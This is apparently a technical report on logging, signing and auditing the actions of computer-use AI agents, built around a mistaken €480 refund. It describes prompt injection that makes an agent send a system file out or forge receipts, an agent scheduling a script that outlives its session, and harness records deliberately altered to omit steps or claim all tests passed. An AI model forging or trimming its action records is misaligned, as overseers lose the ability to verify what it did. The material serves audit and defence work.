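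A browser's log doesn't cover other programs, so logging an agent's work in a desktop accounting package requires a proxy or a system-level recorder. Request headers contain session cookies, which the harness should remove before storing the headers.

### Processes and files

An agent that can run commands also affects parts of the computer outside the browser. On Linux, a recorder can observe this activity with eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a program starting or a file being opened. This requires no changes to the agent's software.

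*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records system events and also captures the agent's traffic with the model. It reads messages inside the encryption library, before outgoing ones are encrypted and after incoming ones are decrypted. It then links the model's replies to system events, partly by looking for events that follow within half a second. In one test, hidden text on a web page got a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool collected 521 events and merged them into 37.

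Matching by time fails when the effect comes much later. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that schedules a script to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script after the agent has exited, so neither the agent's trace nor the list of programs it started links the script's run to the agent. Their tool labels a file when the agent writes it and passes the label on to any program that later opens or runs the file. They haven't yet measured how often a label spreads to unrelated activity or misses a real link.

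*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) compares a kernel recorder with Langfuse, which collects what an agent's software reports about itself. In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program read it later. Langfuse's trace ended with the agent's own software, while the kernel recorder captured the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. The recorder can't observe file access through memory mapping or Linux's io_uring interface, and its labels don't survive a restart.

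These recorders slow the machine only slightly. The slowdown averaged 2.9% for AgentSight, reached at most 8% for AgentLoupe, and was between 0.2% and 3.5% for Agent-Warden. But the tests used coding agents or artificial workloads, so the slowdown for an agent that clicks through a desktop remains unmeasured.

In the refund case, kernel events would show little more than that a browser was running and connected to a server. The tap on the model's traffic would capture the request to type 480.00, but perhaps not the screenshots, because AgentLoupe cuts off each captured message at roughly 128 KiB.

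### When the page and the action are out of step

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between each screenshot and the resulting input as an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked through ten desktop tasks. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds, with a maximum of 13.23 seconds. A faster model would shorten the gap, but the page could still change while the model was working.

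Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed during this gap. Seven clicked the wrong thing when the layout shifted, for example when a pop-up covered the intended button. The other three avoided this because they select elements through the page's structure instead of by position. All ten failed when a price or stock level changed in place. A log of such a run could contain a sensible decision and a wrong result, with nothing to explain how one led to the other.

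Two timestamps and one extra capture usually resolve this. The harness records when it took the screenshot that the model received and when it sent the input. Just before sending the input, it also captures the screen and the target element. In the refund case, if the screenshot the model received before clicking Confirm showed 480.00 in the amount box, the model entered the wrong amount and did not correct it. If that screenshot showed 48.00 but the capture just before the click showed 480.00, the page changed in between, and the shop should look for a fault in the form.

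The capture needs to include the page's structure (the DOM) as well as a screenshot. In one of Xu's tests, the two screenshots were identical to the pixel, although the page had changed so that the click sent the form to a different address. A DOM capture won't show another program's window in front of the browser. Xu built a check that compares the screen and the list of open windows just before each click. It stopped all 180 trials that interfered with the desktop and almost none that altered only the page.

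Jiang and colleagues check the page instead. Their monitor logs changes while the model is working and cancels the action if it finds any. The monitor adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and leaves about 0.13 seconds in which a change could go undetected. An operator who uses such a check should save its list of changes, because the list covers the period that screenshots miss.

Screenshots can also be taken before the page has finished loading. *WaitLens* (2026), a tool designed to wait until an interface is ready, still returned its screenshot too soon in 15.64% of interactions. In one case, the price of a voucher changed after the tool had classified the page as ready. An early screenshot of the refund page might lack the confirmation notice, and a reviewer could conclude that the refund had failed. The simplest remedy is to take a second screenshot a few seconds later and record the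 time of each.

Information can also go out of date over the course of a task. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a clinic's location on the server after the agent had opened the page that listed it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the site displayed nothing further, in two when it got a reminder to check the source, and in 15 when the review page showed the new location. The experiment logs separately when the server sent a page and when the model received an image of it. Without both entries, an investigator can't distinguish an agent that ignored an update from one that never received it. Even with both, the log doesn't show whether the model understood what it received.

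All of this depends on clear labels. *VeriCUA* notes that collections of recorded runs differ on whether the image numbered 4 shows the screen before or after action 4. In the refund run, the fourth action is the click on Confirm, so image 4 would show the amount box under the first convention and the notice under the second. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that found no timestamps in any of the existing agent logs it examined. The paper's own design gives every record a timestamp from the harness and fingerprints of the inputs behind it, so that a reviewer can trace a click to the screenshot it relied on.

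### Order 4471 in every channel

The table below is for a harness that captures the page before and after each of the agent's four actions. The sizes are rough estimates for a plain admin page.

| Channel | Does it contain 480.00? | Does it confirm that the money moved? | Size for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Yes, if one falls between typing and confirming | No, only the page's notice | 1–5 MB |
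| DOM diffs | Usually not | No, only the notice and the new status | Under 50 KB |
| Full DOM snapshots | Only if the tool also reads field values | No, as above | 0.5–4 MB |
| Accessibility tree | Yes, if taken after the typing | No, as above | 50–500 KB |
| Input events | Yes | No | Under 10 KB |
| Network log | Yes, in the request | Nearly: the server's acceptance and a refund number | About 10 KB for the refund request, several MB for all traffic |
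| System events | Only in captured traffic with the model | No | 50–500 KB |

Input events and a single network request would reveal the error, the most important thing to find here, and would take up less space than one screenshot. The shop still has to look up the refund at its payment provider to confirm that the customer received €480.

Images take up most of the space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for 1,000 recorded steps need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, while the text entries that point to them need about half a megabyte. At 300 KB an image, eight images of the refund run take 2.4 MB. A shop with 200 such runs a day would collect 480 MB of images daily and about 88 GB in six months, while text records of 20 KB a run would come to less than 1 GB. Storing 88 GB costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, so a shop of this size has more reason to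 worry about the personal data in its screenshots than about the storage bill.

Continuous video at one megabit per second fills 450 MB an hour, so ten agents working eight hours a day would produce 36 GB daily. Scrapeless, a vendor, claims in its *Session Replay* documentation that recordings of DOM changes are 90% smaller than video, but pages with live data or heavy animation can produce far more changes than usual. Recording a frame only when the screen changes also saves a lot, as does delaying the work of turning frames into video. Browserbase found that customers replay only about 8% of sessions.

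### What current products record by default

An operator who rents a browser for an agent gets some of these channels ready-made, but the defaults vary widely.

Cloudflare's *Session recording* is off by default, and the customer can turn it on only when the session starts. It uses rrweb and hides the contents of every input field, whereas rrweb's default hides only passwords. A replay of the refund would therefore show the agent filling in the amount box but not the amount. To find the amount, a reviewer would need to know to check the separate network log, which can include what the browser sent. Recordings stop after two hours, and Cloudflare deletes them after 30 days.

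Customers also have to turn on AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*, which they do when they set up the browser. It collects DOM changes, user actions, console messages, browser-control events and network traffic. The files go to the customers' own storage, so they decide how long to keep them.

Browserbase, by contrast, records sessions unless the customer turns recording off. It stores the recordings for 31 days, according to *Introducing the Session Replay API*. The video comes with network and console panels. Browserbase directs customers to Playwright's tracing for a HAR file of the traffic.

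None of these recordings includes the prompts sent to the model or its replies. To record calls to the model, many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define how to log each call as a span, an entry with a start and an end. The conventions, which now have their own repository, had the status "Development" in April 2026. According to Greptime (2026), the usual add-on for OpenAI's models logs the text of prompts and replies only if the developer enables it. A default log of the refund would therefore show that the harness called a model several times, but not the model's instruction to type 480.00.

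So an operator could turn on both Cloudflare's replay and OpenTelemetry, leave the other settings at their defaults, and still have no record of the refund amount in either. Before relying on any product, it is worth running one test refund and searching the stored files for the amount.

### A minimum capture set

For low-stakes work, such as reading pages or drafting text that a person will check, the record mainly has to help someone find where a run went wrong. Records of payments, sent messages and permanent deletions need enough evidence to settle a dispute, because nobody can repeat the action to see what happens.

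| What to capture | Low-stakes actions | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's request | Each tool call with its arguments | The same |
| Input sent | Time, coordinates, target element and text | The same, plus the final value of every field in the form |
| Screen | Each image the model received, with its capture time | The same, plus one image just before the input, one just after and one when the page has settled |
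| Page | Address and title | The same, plus the DOM with field values, or the accessibility tree, just before and after |
| Network | Address and status of each request that changes data | The same, plus full request and response bodies without credentials |
| System, if the agent can run commands | Commands run and files written | The same, plus a kernel-level recorder |
| Outcome | The final screen | A fresh lookup in the system that the action changed |

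A harness can't always identify irreversible clicks in advance. One solution is to capture everything on the longer list and hold it briefly in memory. rrweb already supports a version of this. A program can have it take a full snapshot every 200 events and keep only the latest two batches. The harness writes the buffer to storage if the browser then sends a request that changes data, and discards it otherwise.

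Some actions are known in advance, such as clicking Confirm on the shop's refund form. For these, the harness should hold the click until the "before" captures have reached storage. A full disk would then delay refunds, but the shop wouldn't pay out money without a record.

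## Signing action records and checking the signatures

The captures from the refund run are ordinary files, and anyone who can write to the shop's storage can replace them. An administrator could hide the tenfold error by changing 480.00 to 48.00 in the keystroke log and swapping in an edited screenshot. A signed receipt makes such a change detectable. Its further value depends mostly on who holds the signing key and whether anyone outside the shop keeps a few bytes of the log.

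### A receipt for the click on Confirm

The shop might record the last of the agent's four actions like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "seq": 4,
  "actor": {"agent": "refund-agent", "user": "support-17"},
  "authority": {"grant": null, "ticket": "T-8820", "policy": "refund-rules-v2"},
  "tool": "browser.click",
  "arguments": {"target": "button#confirm", "order": "4471",
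                "amount": "480.00", "currency": "EUR"},
  "before": "sha256:9b2e...",
  "after": "sha256:c07a...",
  "result": {"click_sent": true, "http_status": 200, "refund_id": "R-20931"},
  "time": "2026-06-12T10:14:08.310Z",
  "previous": "sha256:e5f1..."
}
```

SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns input of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a way to find two inputs with the same output. The two hashes cover the screenshot and page structure from just before and just after the click. The images can be stored separately, and if someone edits one, its hash no longer matches.

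A click's arguments are only a target and a position, so the receipt also needs the values in the form at the time of the click. Under `result`, the shop should record the harness's action (sending the click) separately from the response (the server's status code and a refund number). Sahu's format has a single true-or-false field for success, which for a click could mean either that the harness sent it or that the refund succeeded.

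The `authority` field is the weakest part of the receipt because nobody issued a grant for this refund, so the field can cite only the ticket and the shop's rules. Two proposals would give it a signed authorisation to cite. In *HDP* (2026), a signature covers the person who authorised the task and the scope they allowed, and each agent that receives the task adds a signed, numbered entry. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs the scope, the time window and a hash of the operator's instructions before the agent starts. As with a grant, the scope would have to include the refund amount.

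The receipt includes a result, so the harness can write it only after the click. If the harness crashes after the click but before writing the receipt, the money has been spent and there is no record of it. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that handles this problem by saving each decision to disk before the action runs. A shop could similarly save one receipt before each click on Confirm and a second after the server replies.

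### Turning a receipt into fixed bytes

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but JSON, the text format used above, allows many ways to write the same content. A program that opens the receipt and saves it again may reorder the fields or drop the spaces. The signature check would then fail even though the content is the same.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out a common remedy. The signer and the verifier each remove the spaces between items, sort the field names at every level, keep lists in their original order, write numbers and strings the way JavaScript does, and encode the result as UTF-8. For example, `{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 480.00}` becomes `{"amount":480,"currency":"EUR"}`.

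The trailing zeros are lost, which removes some evidence of what the agent typed. Long numbers lose more because JavaScript keeps only about 16 significant digits. The payment references 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992, and no one could tell them apart by checking the signature. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long numbers as strings. For quantities, Sahu recommends strings or whole numbers of a small unit such as cents.

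RFC 8785 also forbids duplicate field names. Without that rule, a receipt could contain `amount` twice, and the verifier might read one value while a reviewer's screen displayed the other.

The designs don't all follow the same rule. Sahu fixes the order of the outer fields and sorts only the inner ones. The Acta draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), allows two layouts with different signed bytes. A verifier that applies the wrong rule will reject genuine receipts, so an operator should store the format's name and version with the receipts.

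### How an Ed25519 signature works

Most of these designs use Ed25519, a signature scheme based on an elliptic curve. The signer chooses a secret number *a* and publishes *A* = *aB*, where *B* is a fixed point on the curve. Computing *A* from *a* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *a* from *A*.

To sign a message *M*, the signer derives a second secret *r* from the key and the message. The signer then computes *R* = *rB* and *k* = H(*R* ‖ *A* ‖ *M*), where H is a hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Finally, the signer computes *S* = *r* + *ka*, modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the 64-byte pair (*R*, *S*).

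The verifier recomputes *k* from the message received and checks that *SB* = *R* + *kA*. This holds for a genuine signature because *SB* = *rB* + *kaB*. If someone has changed 480.00 to 48.00 in the message, *k* is different and the equation fails.

Some systems use an HMAC tag instead of a signature because it takes less computation. The same secret makes and checks the tag, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that issues receipts this way, as QR codes that people can forward or photograph. In its tests, 94% of the codes survived across all channels, 97% survived screenshots and cropping, and no forgery made with a wrong key passed the check. HMAC tags are useful when the gateway checks its own receipts, but a customer in a dispute with the gateway's operator needs a true signature.

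### A four-entry chain, and what breaks when someone edits it

Signatures on separate receipts don't reveal a deletion. For that, each entry has to depend on the one before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry *i*, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, the chain rule is *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ):

```
e1  click Refund        h1 = H(h0 ‖ e1)
e2  click amount box    h2 = H(h1 ‖ e2)
e3  type "480.00"       h3 = H(h2 ‖ e3)
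e4  click Confirm       h4 = H(h3 ‖ e4)
```

Suppose the administrator changes *e*₃ to `type "48.00"` and nothing else. The first two hashes still match. The hash the verifier computes for entry 3 differs from the stored *h*₃, and using it to compute the next hash gives a different *h*₄ as well.

But the administrator can repair the chain by recomputing *h*₃ and *h*₄, which takes almost no time and needs no secret. Receipt formats make this harder by putting the link to the previous entry inside the next signed receipt, so repairing the chain requires the signing key. In Sahu's published test of two linked receipts, changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first receipt causes a signature failure at line 1 and a broken link at line 2.

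The table shows three checks on the refund run. After the fourth action, someone outside the shop stored the checkpoint, which consists of the number of entries and the latest hash.

| What someone does to the receipts | Signatures | Links | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits receipt 3 without the key | Fail at 3 | Fail at 4 | Fails |
| Edits receipt 4 without the key | Fail at 4 | Pass | Fails |
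| Deletes receipt 3 | Pass | Fail at 4 | Fails |
| Deletes receipt 4 | Pass | Pass | Fails |
| Edits receipt 3, then re-signs 3 and 4 with the key | Pass | Pass | Fails |
| Never records one of the actions | Pass | Pass | Passes |

The fourth row is the main practical concern. Farley points out that the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually the latest, and cutting off the end of a chain leaves every remaining link intact. No protection of the log itself covers the last row. Zhao cites a test in which a harness log's own hash chain flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged them all.

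The two IETF drafts differ in what they hash to link each record to the previous one. Farley puts the whole previous receipt, signature included, into canonical form and hashes it, so the change is visible if the operator later signs the same content again with a new key. Sahu hashes the previous line exactly as stored, so a verifier can check the links without canonicalisation software.

Developers could easily miss that Sahu's choice leaves any fields they add to the format unsigned. Only the link in the next receipt protects those fields, so they are unprotected in the last receipt of a log. It's safer to put the hashes of captures inside `params`, the signed field for details of the action.

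A chain also needs to have only one writer at a time. If two agents append to the same log at once, both may link to the same entry and split the chain. Zhou prevents this by making them take turns. A test with 20 simultaneous actions produced one intact chain with all 20 entries.

### Merkle trees

To check a chain against a checkpoint, a verifier needs every entry from the receipt being checked up to the checkpoint. For an early receipt in a log of a million entries, at about a kilobyte each, that is roughly a gigabyte of data, most of it about other customers.

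A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For the four receipts:

```
a1 = H(0 ‖ e1)   a2 = H(0 ‖ e2)   a3 = H(0 ‖ e3)   a4 = H(0 ‖ e4)
b1 = H(1 ‖ a1 ‖ a2)               b2 = H(1 ‖ a3 ‖ a4)
root = H(1 ‖ b1 ‖ b2)
```

The leading byte is 0 for an entry and 1 for a pair, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

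An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log. To prove that receipt 3 belongs under the root, the shop supplies the receipt with *a*₄ and *b*₁. The reader computes *a*₃, then *b*₂, then the root, and compares the result with the checkpoint. The reader learns nothing about the contents of the other three receipts unless someone can guess them. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

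The shop uses a consistency proof to show that it has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the customer's lawyer holds the root of the first four entries and the log now has six. The shop supplies *b*₃, the hash of the new pair, and the lawyer checks that H(1 ‖ old root ‖ *b*₃) equals the new root. If the shop has rewritten receipt 3, it can't find a *b*₃ that passes this check. For large logs, this proof is about as small as an inclusion proof.

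*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses these two proofs to check whether a log has been tampered with. The design assumes that nobody trusts the logger, and auditors repeatedly ask it to prove that particular events are still in the log and that its current state is consistent with its past. The prototype handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second. However, the design protects only events recorded before the logger became dishonest, and auditors have to request the proofs.

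Farley also puts a tree inside each receipt, with one leaf for each field and a random value mixed into each leaf. The shop could then show an auditor the amount and prove that it belongs to the signed receipt without revealing the customer's name. Software has to build the tree exactly as specified. With five fields, the proof for the fifth takes one hash, but programs that pad the tree to eight leaves require three.

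### Checkpoints and trusted time

A root that only the shop holds does not protect a customer, because the shop can recompute it. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta addressed this problem in 1991 by linking the hashes of documents into a chain. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*. Surety would have to replace the printed copies too in order to rewrite an old entry undetected.

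A simpler mechanism is enough for an agent's log. Halo-record, an open-source logger, chains entries without signing them, and an outside witness stores the number of records and the latest hash (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*). If an operator deletes a day of records and recomputes the chain, the number of records no longer matches the witness's count. If the vendor runs the witness itself, the check gives assurance to the vendor but not to its customer.

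Only entries older than the latest checkpoint have this protection. Zhou tested a log of 600 entries with the last checkpoint at 400. Cutting the log to 350 entries triggered the alarm, but cutting it to 550 did not. The shop in the example has 200 runs a day with four receipts each, so it could lose up to 800 receipts between daily checkpoints. Zhou's checkpoints are under 200 bytes, so sending one after every run would add very little data. The released software prepares the checkpoints, but the operator has to send them.

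Public transparency logs, such as Rekor, run by the Linux Foundation's Sigstore project, can serve as the outside party. Rekor returns an inclusion proof and a signed time for each entry. Farley lists a working trial with receipts. A log's operator could still show one history to the customer and another to the auditor, each consistent in itself. The customer and auditor can discover this only by comparing the roots they received or by relying on witnesses who sign a single root for everyone.

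The time in a receipt comes from the signer's own clock, which the operator can set. A timestamp authority provides independent evidence of the time by receiving a hash, attaching the time and signing both. If the shop sends it the latest hash of the chain, the authority's signed token shows that all the entries behind that hash existed by then. The token doesn't show how long they had existed, so the entries could still be older than their recorded times.

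### Who holds the key

Everything so far assumes that the person who wants to alter the record doesn't have the signing key. Often that person does.

The signing key is easiest to keep inside the agent's own process. Agent Receipts (2026), an open-source project, does this in its quick-start code and marks that code as unfit for production: "Anyone with code execution in the agent can forge receipts." Computer-use agents are particularly exposed because they read pages written by strangers and many can run commands. If hidden text on a page gets the agent to run a script in that process, the script can sign a false record that makes the run look harmless. A signature from such a key protects against little other than changes by people who later handle the file.

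A harness can better protect the signing key by running the agent's commands in a sandbox and keeping the key outside, where a hijacked command can't reach it. But a bug in the harness can still produce false receipts, and the operator can still sign anything.

In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey found a way to protect earlier log entries after a break-in. After each entry, the logging machine uses a one-way function to derive a new key from the old one, then destroys the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can recompute the rest. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 doesn't have the keys needed to forge entries 1 to 3. If the machine signed every entry with the same Ed25519 key, the intruder could re-sign the whole history.

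Another arrangement gives the signing key to a separate program. In Agent Receipts' *agent-receipts-daemon* (2026), the agent's software sends a description of each event to a background process that holds the key. That process adds the sequence number, the previous hash, the time of arrival and the calling program's identity, which it gets from the operating system. Callers can't forge these fields, but they can still misreport the action because the process signs the description it receives.

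By default, the key file is in the user's home directory and only that user's account can read it. An agent that runs commands under the same account could also read it, so the signing process should have its own account. In the May 2026 version, the project's proxy and developer libraries still signed inside their own processes.

A proxy or gateway between the agent and its tools can sign a request as it passes. The signed request is better evidence than a description sent afterwards, especially if the gateway runs on another machine, as in *aiAuthZ*. The proxy's location determines what it can record. A proxy for tool calls might record a click at position (612, 408), while one on the browser's connection would record a refund request for 480.00 if it can decrypt the traffic. Neither records actions that take another route, and the operator usually runs both proxies.

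The receiving service can record what reached it, and the agent can't sign on its behalf. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service signs a record of each call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. For order 4471, a signature from the shop's own server would add little, because the shop runs both the agent and the order system. A signature from the payment provider would be much stronger evidence.

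To deal with stolen keys, Sello also has the owner reject any receipt that the public log accepted at or after the moment the service revoked the key. The owner relies on the log's time because a thief can put any date into a receipt but can't choose when the log accepts it.

The difficulty is getting services to take part. Figuera puts adoption at zero and admits that services have no particular reason to sign. Sello also requires each call from the agent to include a token containing the owner's encryption key. An agent clicking through a logged-in admin page sends only the session's cookies, so the page would need changing first. A service can also collude with the operator, and an agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts.

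### The 2026 designs compared

| Design | Who signs | Where the €480 would appear | Reported size and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | Usually a proxy that checks policy | As a hash, or in a separate spending receipt | None |
| Sahu | The program beside the agent that enforces policy | In `params`, if the operator puts it there | None |
| Figuera | The service that receives the call | As part of a hash of the request | 467 bytes; 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to check |
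| Zhou | A monitor on the agent's machine | In the exported copy of the action | 977 bytes plus a 978-byte export; about 85 ms per action, 184 ms to issue, 174 ms to check |
| Hu and colleagues | Nobody; a trusted recorder computes hashes | In the agent's statement or its source, if either contains it | 0.19 ms to write, 0.47 ms to check |

The speeds aren't comparable. Figuera timed the cryptography in a program that was already running and left out network time. Zhou's 85 ms includes evaluating the policy and waiting for the disk, and the times for issuing and checking include starting the program. For an agent that spends several seconds on each step, any of these delays is tolerable.

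Farley's decision receipt alone would not have settled the dispute over order 4471. For privacy, the draft forbids putting the tool's arguments in the receipt, though it also allows an optional preview of up to 256 characters of the tool's input, which seems to contradict this. A shop would have to store the arguments separately and put their hash in the receipt. Farley asks for another receipt after execution to show that the tool ran.

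A receipt in CATP copies some fields, such as the decision and the tool's name, from an entry in the audit log. Zhou tested a verifier on validly signed receipts whose copied fields contradicted the log. The first version of the verifier accepted five of these receipts and gave the right answer in only 8 of 13 cases. After Zhou added a direct comparison of each field with the log, it got all 13 right.

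A second test showed that CATP can lose information before hashing, which no verifier can recover. CATP first translates each agent's request into a common form. For one agent, it joined a command's arguments with spaces, so a command with the single argument "a b" and one with the two arguments "a" and "b" became the same action with the same hash, even though they print different things when run. A computer-use harness could make the same mistake by reducing "type 480.00 into Amount" to "type text". CATP did enforce its decisions in all eight trials with two real coding agents, and the actions it denied never took place.

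*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes receipts for the agent's closing message instead of its clicks. Each receipt ties a statement in the agent's answer to the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps that led there. When the researchers substituted parts of one record into another, the full check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts. For claims moved between answers, a citation and a separate log caught only 18%, and adding a shared run number raised that to 23%, so most of the detection evidently comes from binding the parts together.

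The scheme has no signatures, assumes an honest recorder, and doesn't check whether a source supports a claim. In a smaller test, it rejected all 144 structurally damaged records, but a simple word-matching rule for checking support accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. For example, the agent's message that it had refunded order 4471 "as asked" could have a valid receipt pointing to the page's confirmation notice, even if the notice doesn't show that anyone asked for the refund.

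None of these formats is an adopted standard, so a vendor that advertises "IETF receipts" is describing a proposal. Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF's status page lists the June revision of Farley's draft as an individual document with no RFC stream, meaning that no IETF group has adopted it. Sahu's is also an individual draft, and it surveys seven similar ones. Even RFC 8785, which several of the drafts rely on, is an informational document outside the standards track.

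### Checking a receipt, step by step

The procedure below combines the steps in the two drafts with the comparison that Zhou's first verifier lacked.

1. Get the signer's public key from a source other than the receipt, such as a contract or the signer's own website, and find out who controls the private key. Farley calls a signature checked with a key from the receipt itself "strictly worse than no signature at all", because a forger can supply both.
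2. Keep the file exactly as received. Treat a line that doesn't parse, or that contains duplicate field names, as a failure and report its position.
3. Rebuild the signed bytes under the rule for that format and version, and verify the signature.
4. Check each link to the previous receipt, and check that no sequence number is missing.
5. Hash the stored screenshots and page captures and compare the results with the receipt. Compare every field that the receipt copies from another record with the original.
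6. Compare the number of entries and the latest hash or root with a checkpoint from outside the operator's control. If there is a time token, verify that too.
7. Report each result separately. Without an outside checkpoint, report that the entries are unaltered and that their completeness is unknown.

An auditor should not reject a receipt because it is old. Farley's suggested 24-hour limit applies only to receipts that someone presents as a current permission.

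If the signature is valid and the key is the right one, the auditor has established two things:

- Someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes.
- Nobody has changed the bytes since.

The signature does not establish any of the following:

- that the signer's description of the action is true;
- that the action ran, or had the effect the receipt gives;
- that the person or agent in the `actor` field was really involved;
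- that anyone authorised the action, or understood what they were approving;
- that the action happened at the stated time;
- that the log contains every receipt, or that every action produced one;
- that other readers received the same log.

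## Comparing the agent's record with one it did not write

A harness can leave an action out of the log before signing it, and every check on the signed log will still pass. Suppose the shop claims that every refund its agent issued on 13 June matched the support ticket, and the agent's log for that day lists three matching refunds. The signatures verify and no sequence number is missing. An auditor who has only this log can't tell whether the agent issued just those three refunds or also a fourth for the wrong amount.

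Zhao proves that no method of reading the log can settle whether the fourth refund happened. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the fourth refund happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

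Hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help reveal an action missing from the agent's record, because they protect only the entries that the harness submitted. An independent record doesn't help either if the missing action wouldn't affect it. For example, the shop's mail gateway is outside the agent's control, but a wrong refund wouldn't change its log.

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it, as email tx-23 showed. One authenticated exception proves the claim false, no matter how many other entries are missing. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have included any refund that contradicted it, and even these may not be enough if the agent could bypass them.

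The proof relies on Zhao's assumptions that the audited party may omit actions but never invents any, and that outside records are accurate and safe from its interference. If the audited party could also invent entries, its log would support a claim even less. Contradictions would also be less certain, because an entry in the log would no longer prove that the action took place.

Invented entries do occur, sometimes by accident. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compared 2,334 public records from an airline-booking benchmark with the raw logs of the agents' tool calls. In 68% of the records, the list of the agent's actions included steps by the benchmark's grading software, which had replayed the reference solution in the same environment. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution. A comparison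 therefore has to check both for actions missing from the agent's log and for logged actions missing from the outside record.

### What Hearsay found when the harness is the only writer

Dai and colleagues named their study after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove that conduct. They ran five coding-agent harnesses on fourteen tasks, twice each, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 then drove 84 on three of the harnesses.

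Their separate audit of sixteen frameworks found none with a record that an outsider could check. The audit used language models to read the source code, and one model had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the other, which had received none from the first model. People re-judged a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one, though it seems unlikely that both models overlooked a separate logging system in the same code base. The audit also excluded closed-source products such as Claude Code.

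The 28 falsified records mentioned earlier, which passed a hash-chain check, came from aider, a coding tool. The researchers added the chain to aider and modified the tool to misreport as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The chain verified every time because it covered whatever aider had written.

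SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, lost content without any tampering. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing. SWE-agent accepts one call per turn, so when the model sent several together, the harness rejected them all, requested a single call, and saved neither the model's reply nor its own rejection. This accounts for 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 contained an argument that the harness rejects, and two remain unexplained.

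Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But a computer-use model also sends several actions at once, so a browser harness that refused such a bundle in the same way would leave a similar gap.

### How often readers noticed a false record

The study also tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record. The researchers made one change to a copy of each of 115 records: they removed an entry, altered one or added one for something that never happened. They repaired their editing script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown it beside the clean one. Three models then read altered and clean copies in separate sessions. Twenty volunteers also judged the copies, with each copy's verdict decided by a majority of three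 people.

| Reader | Named the fault the agent was fixing | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. The human participants were more cautious and missed more, catching 16 of 46 omissions, 7 of 28 rewrites and 19 of 41 fabrications. They were acquaintances of the researchers, and a separate group of five did the fault-finding task, so the results are weak evidence of how professional auditors would perform.

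Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether the falsified aider records were faithful accounts. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest records. Claude did far better on the invented paragraph, flagging all 14 records that contained it. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, the same number as among the honest records. Newer models may detect more omissions, but if someone removes an entry cleanly enough, the record will contain no evidence that it is missing.

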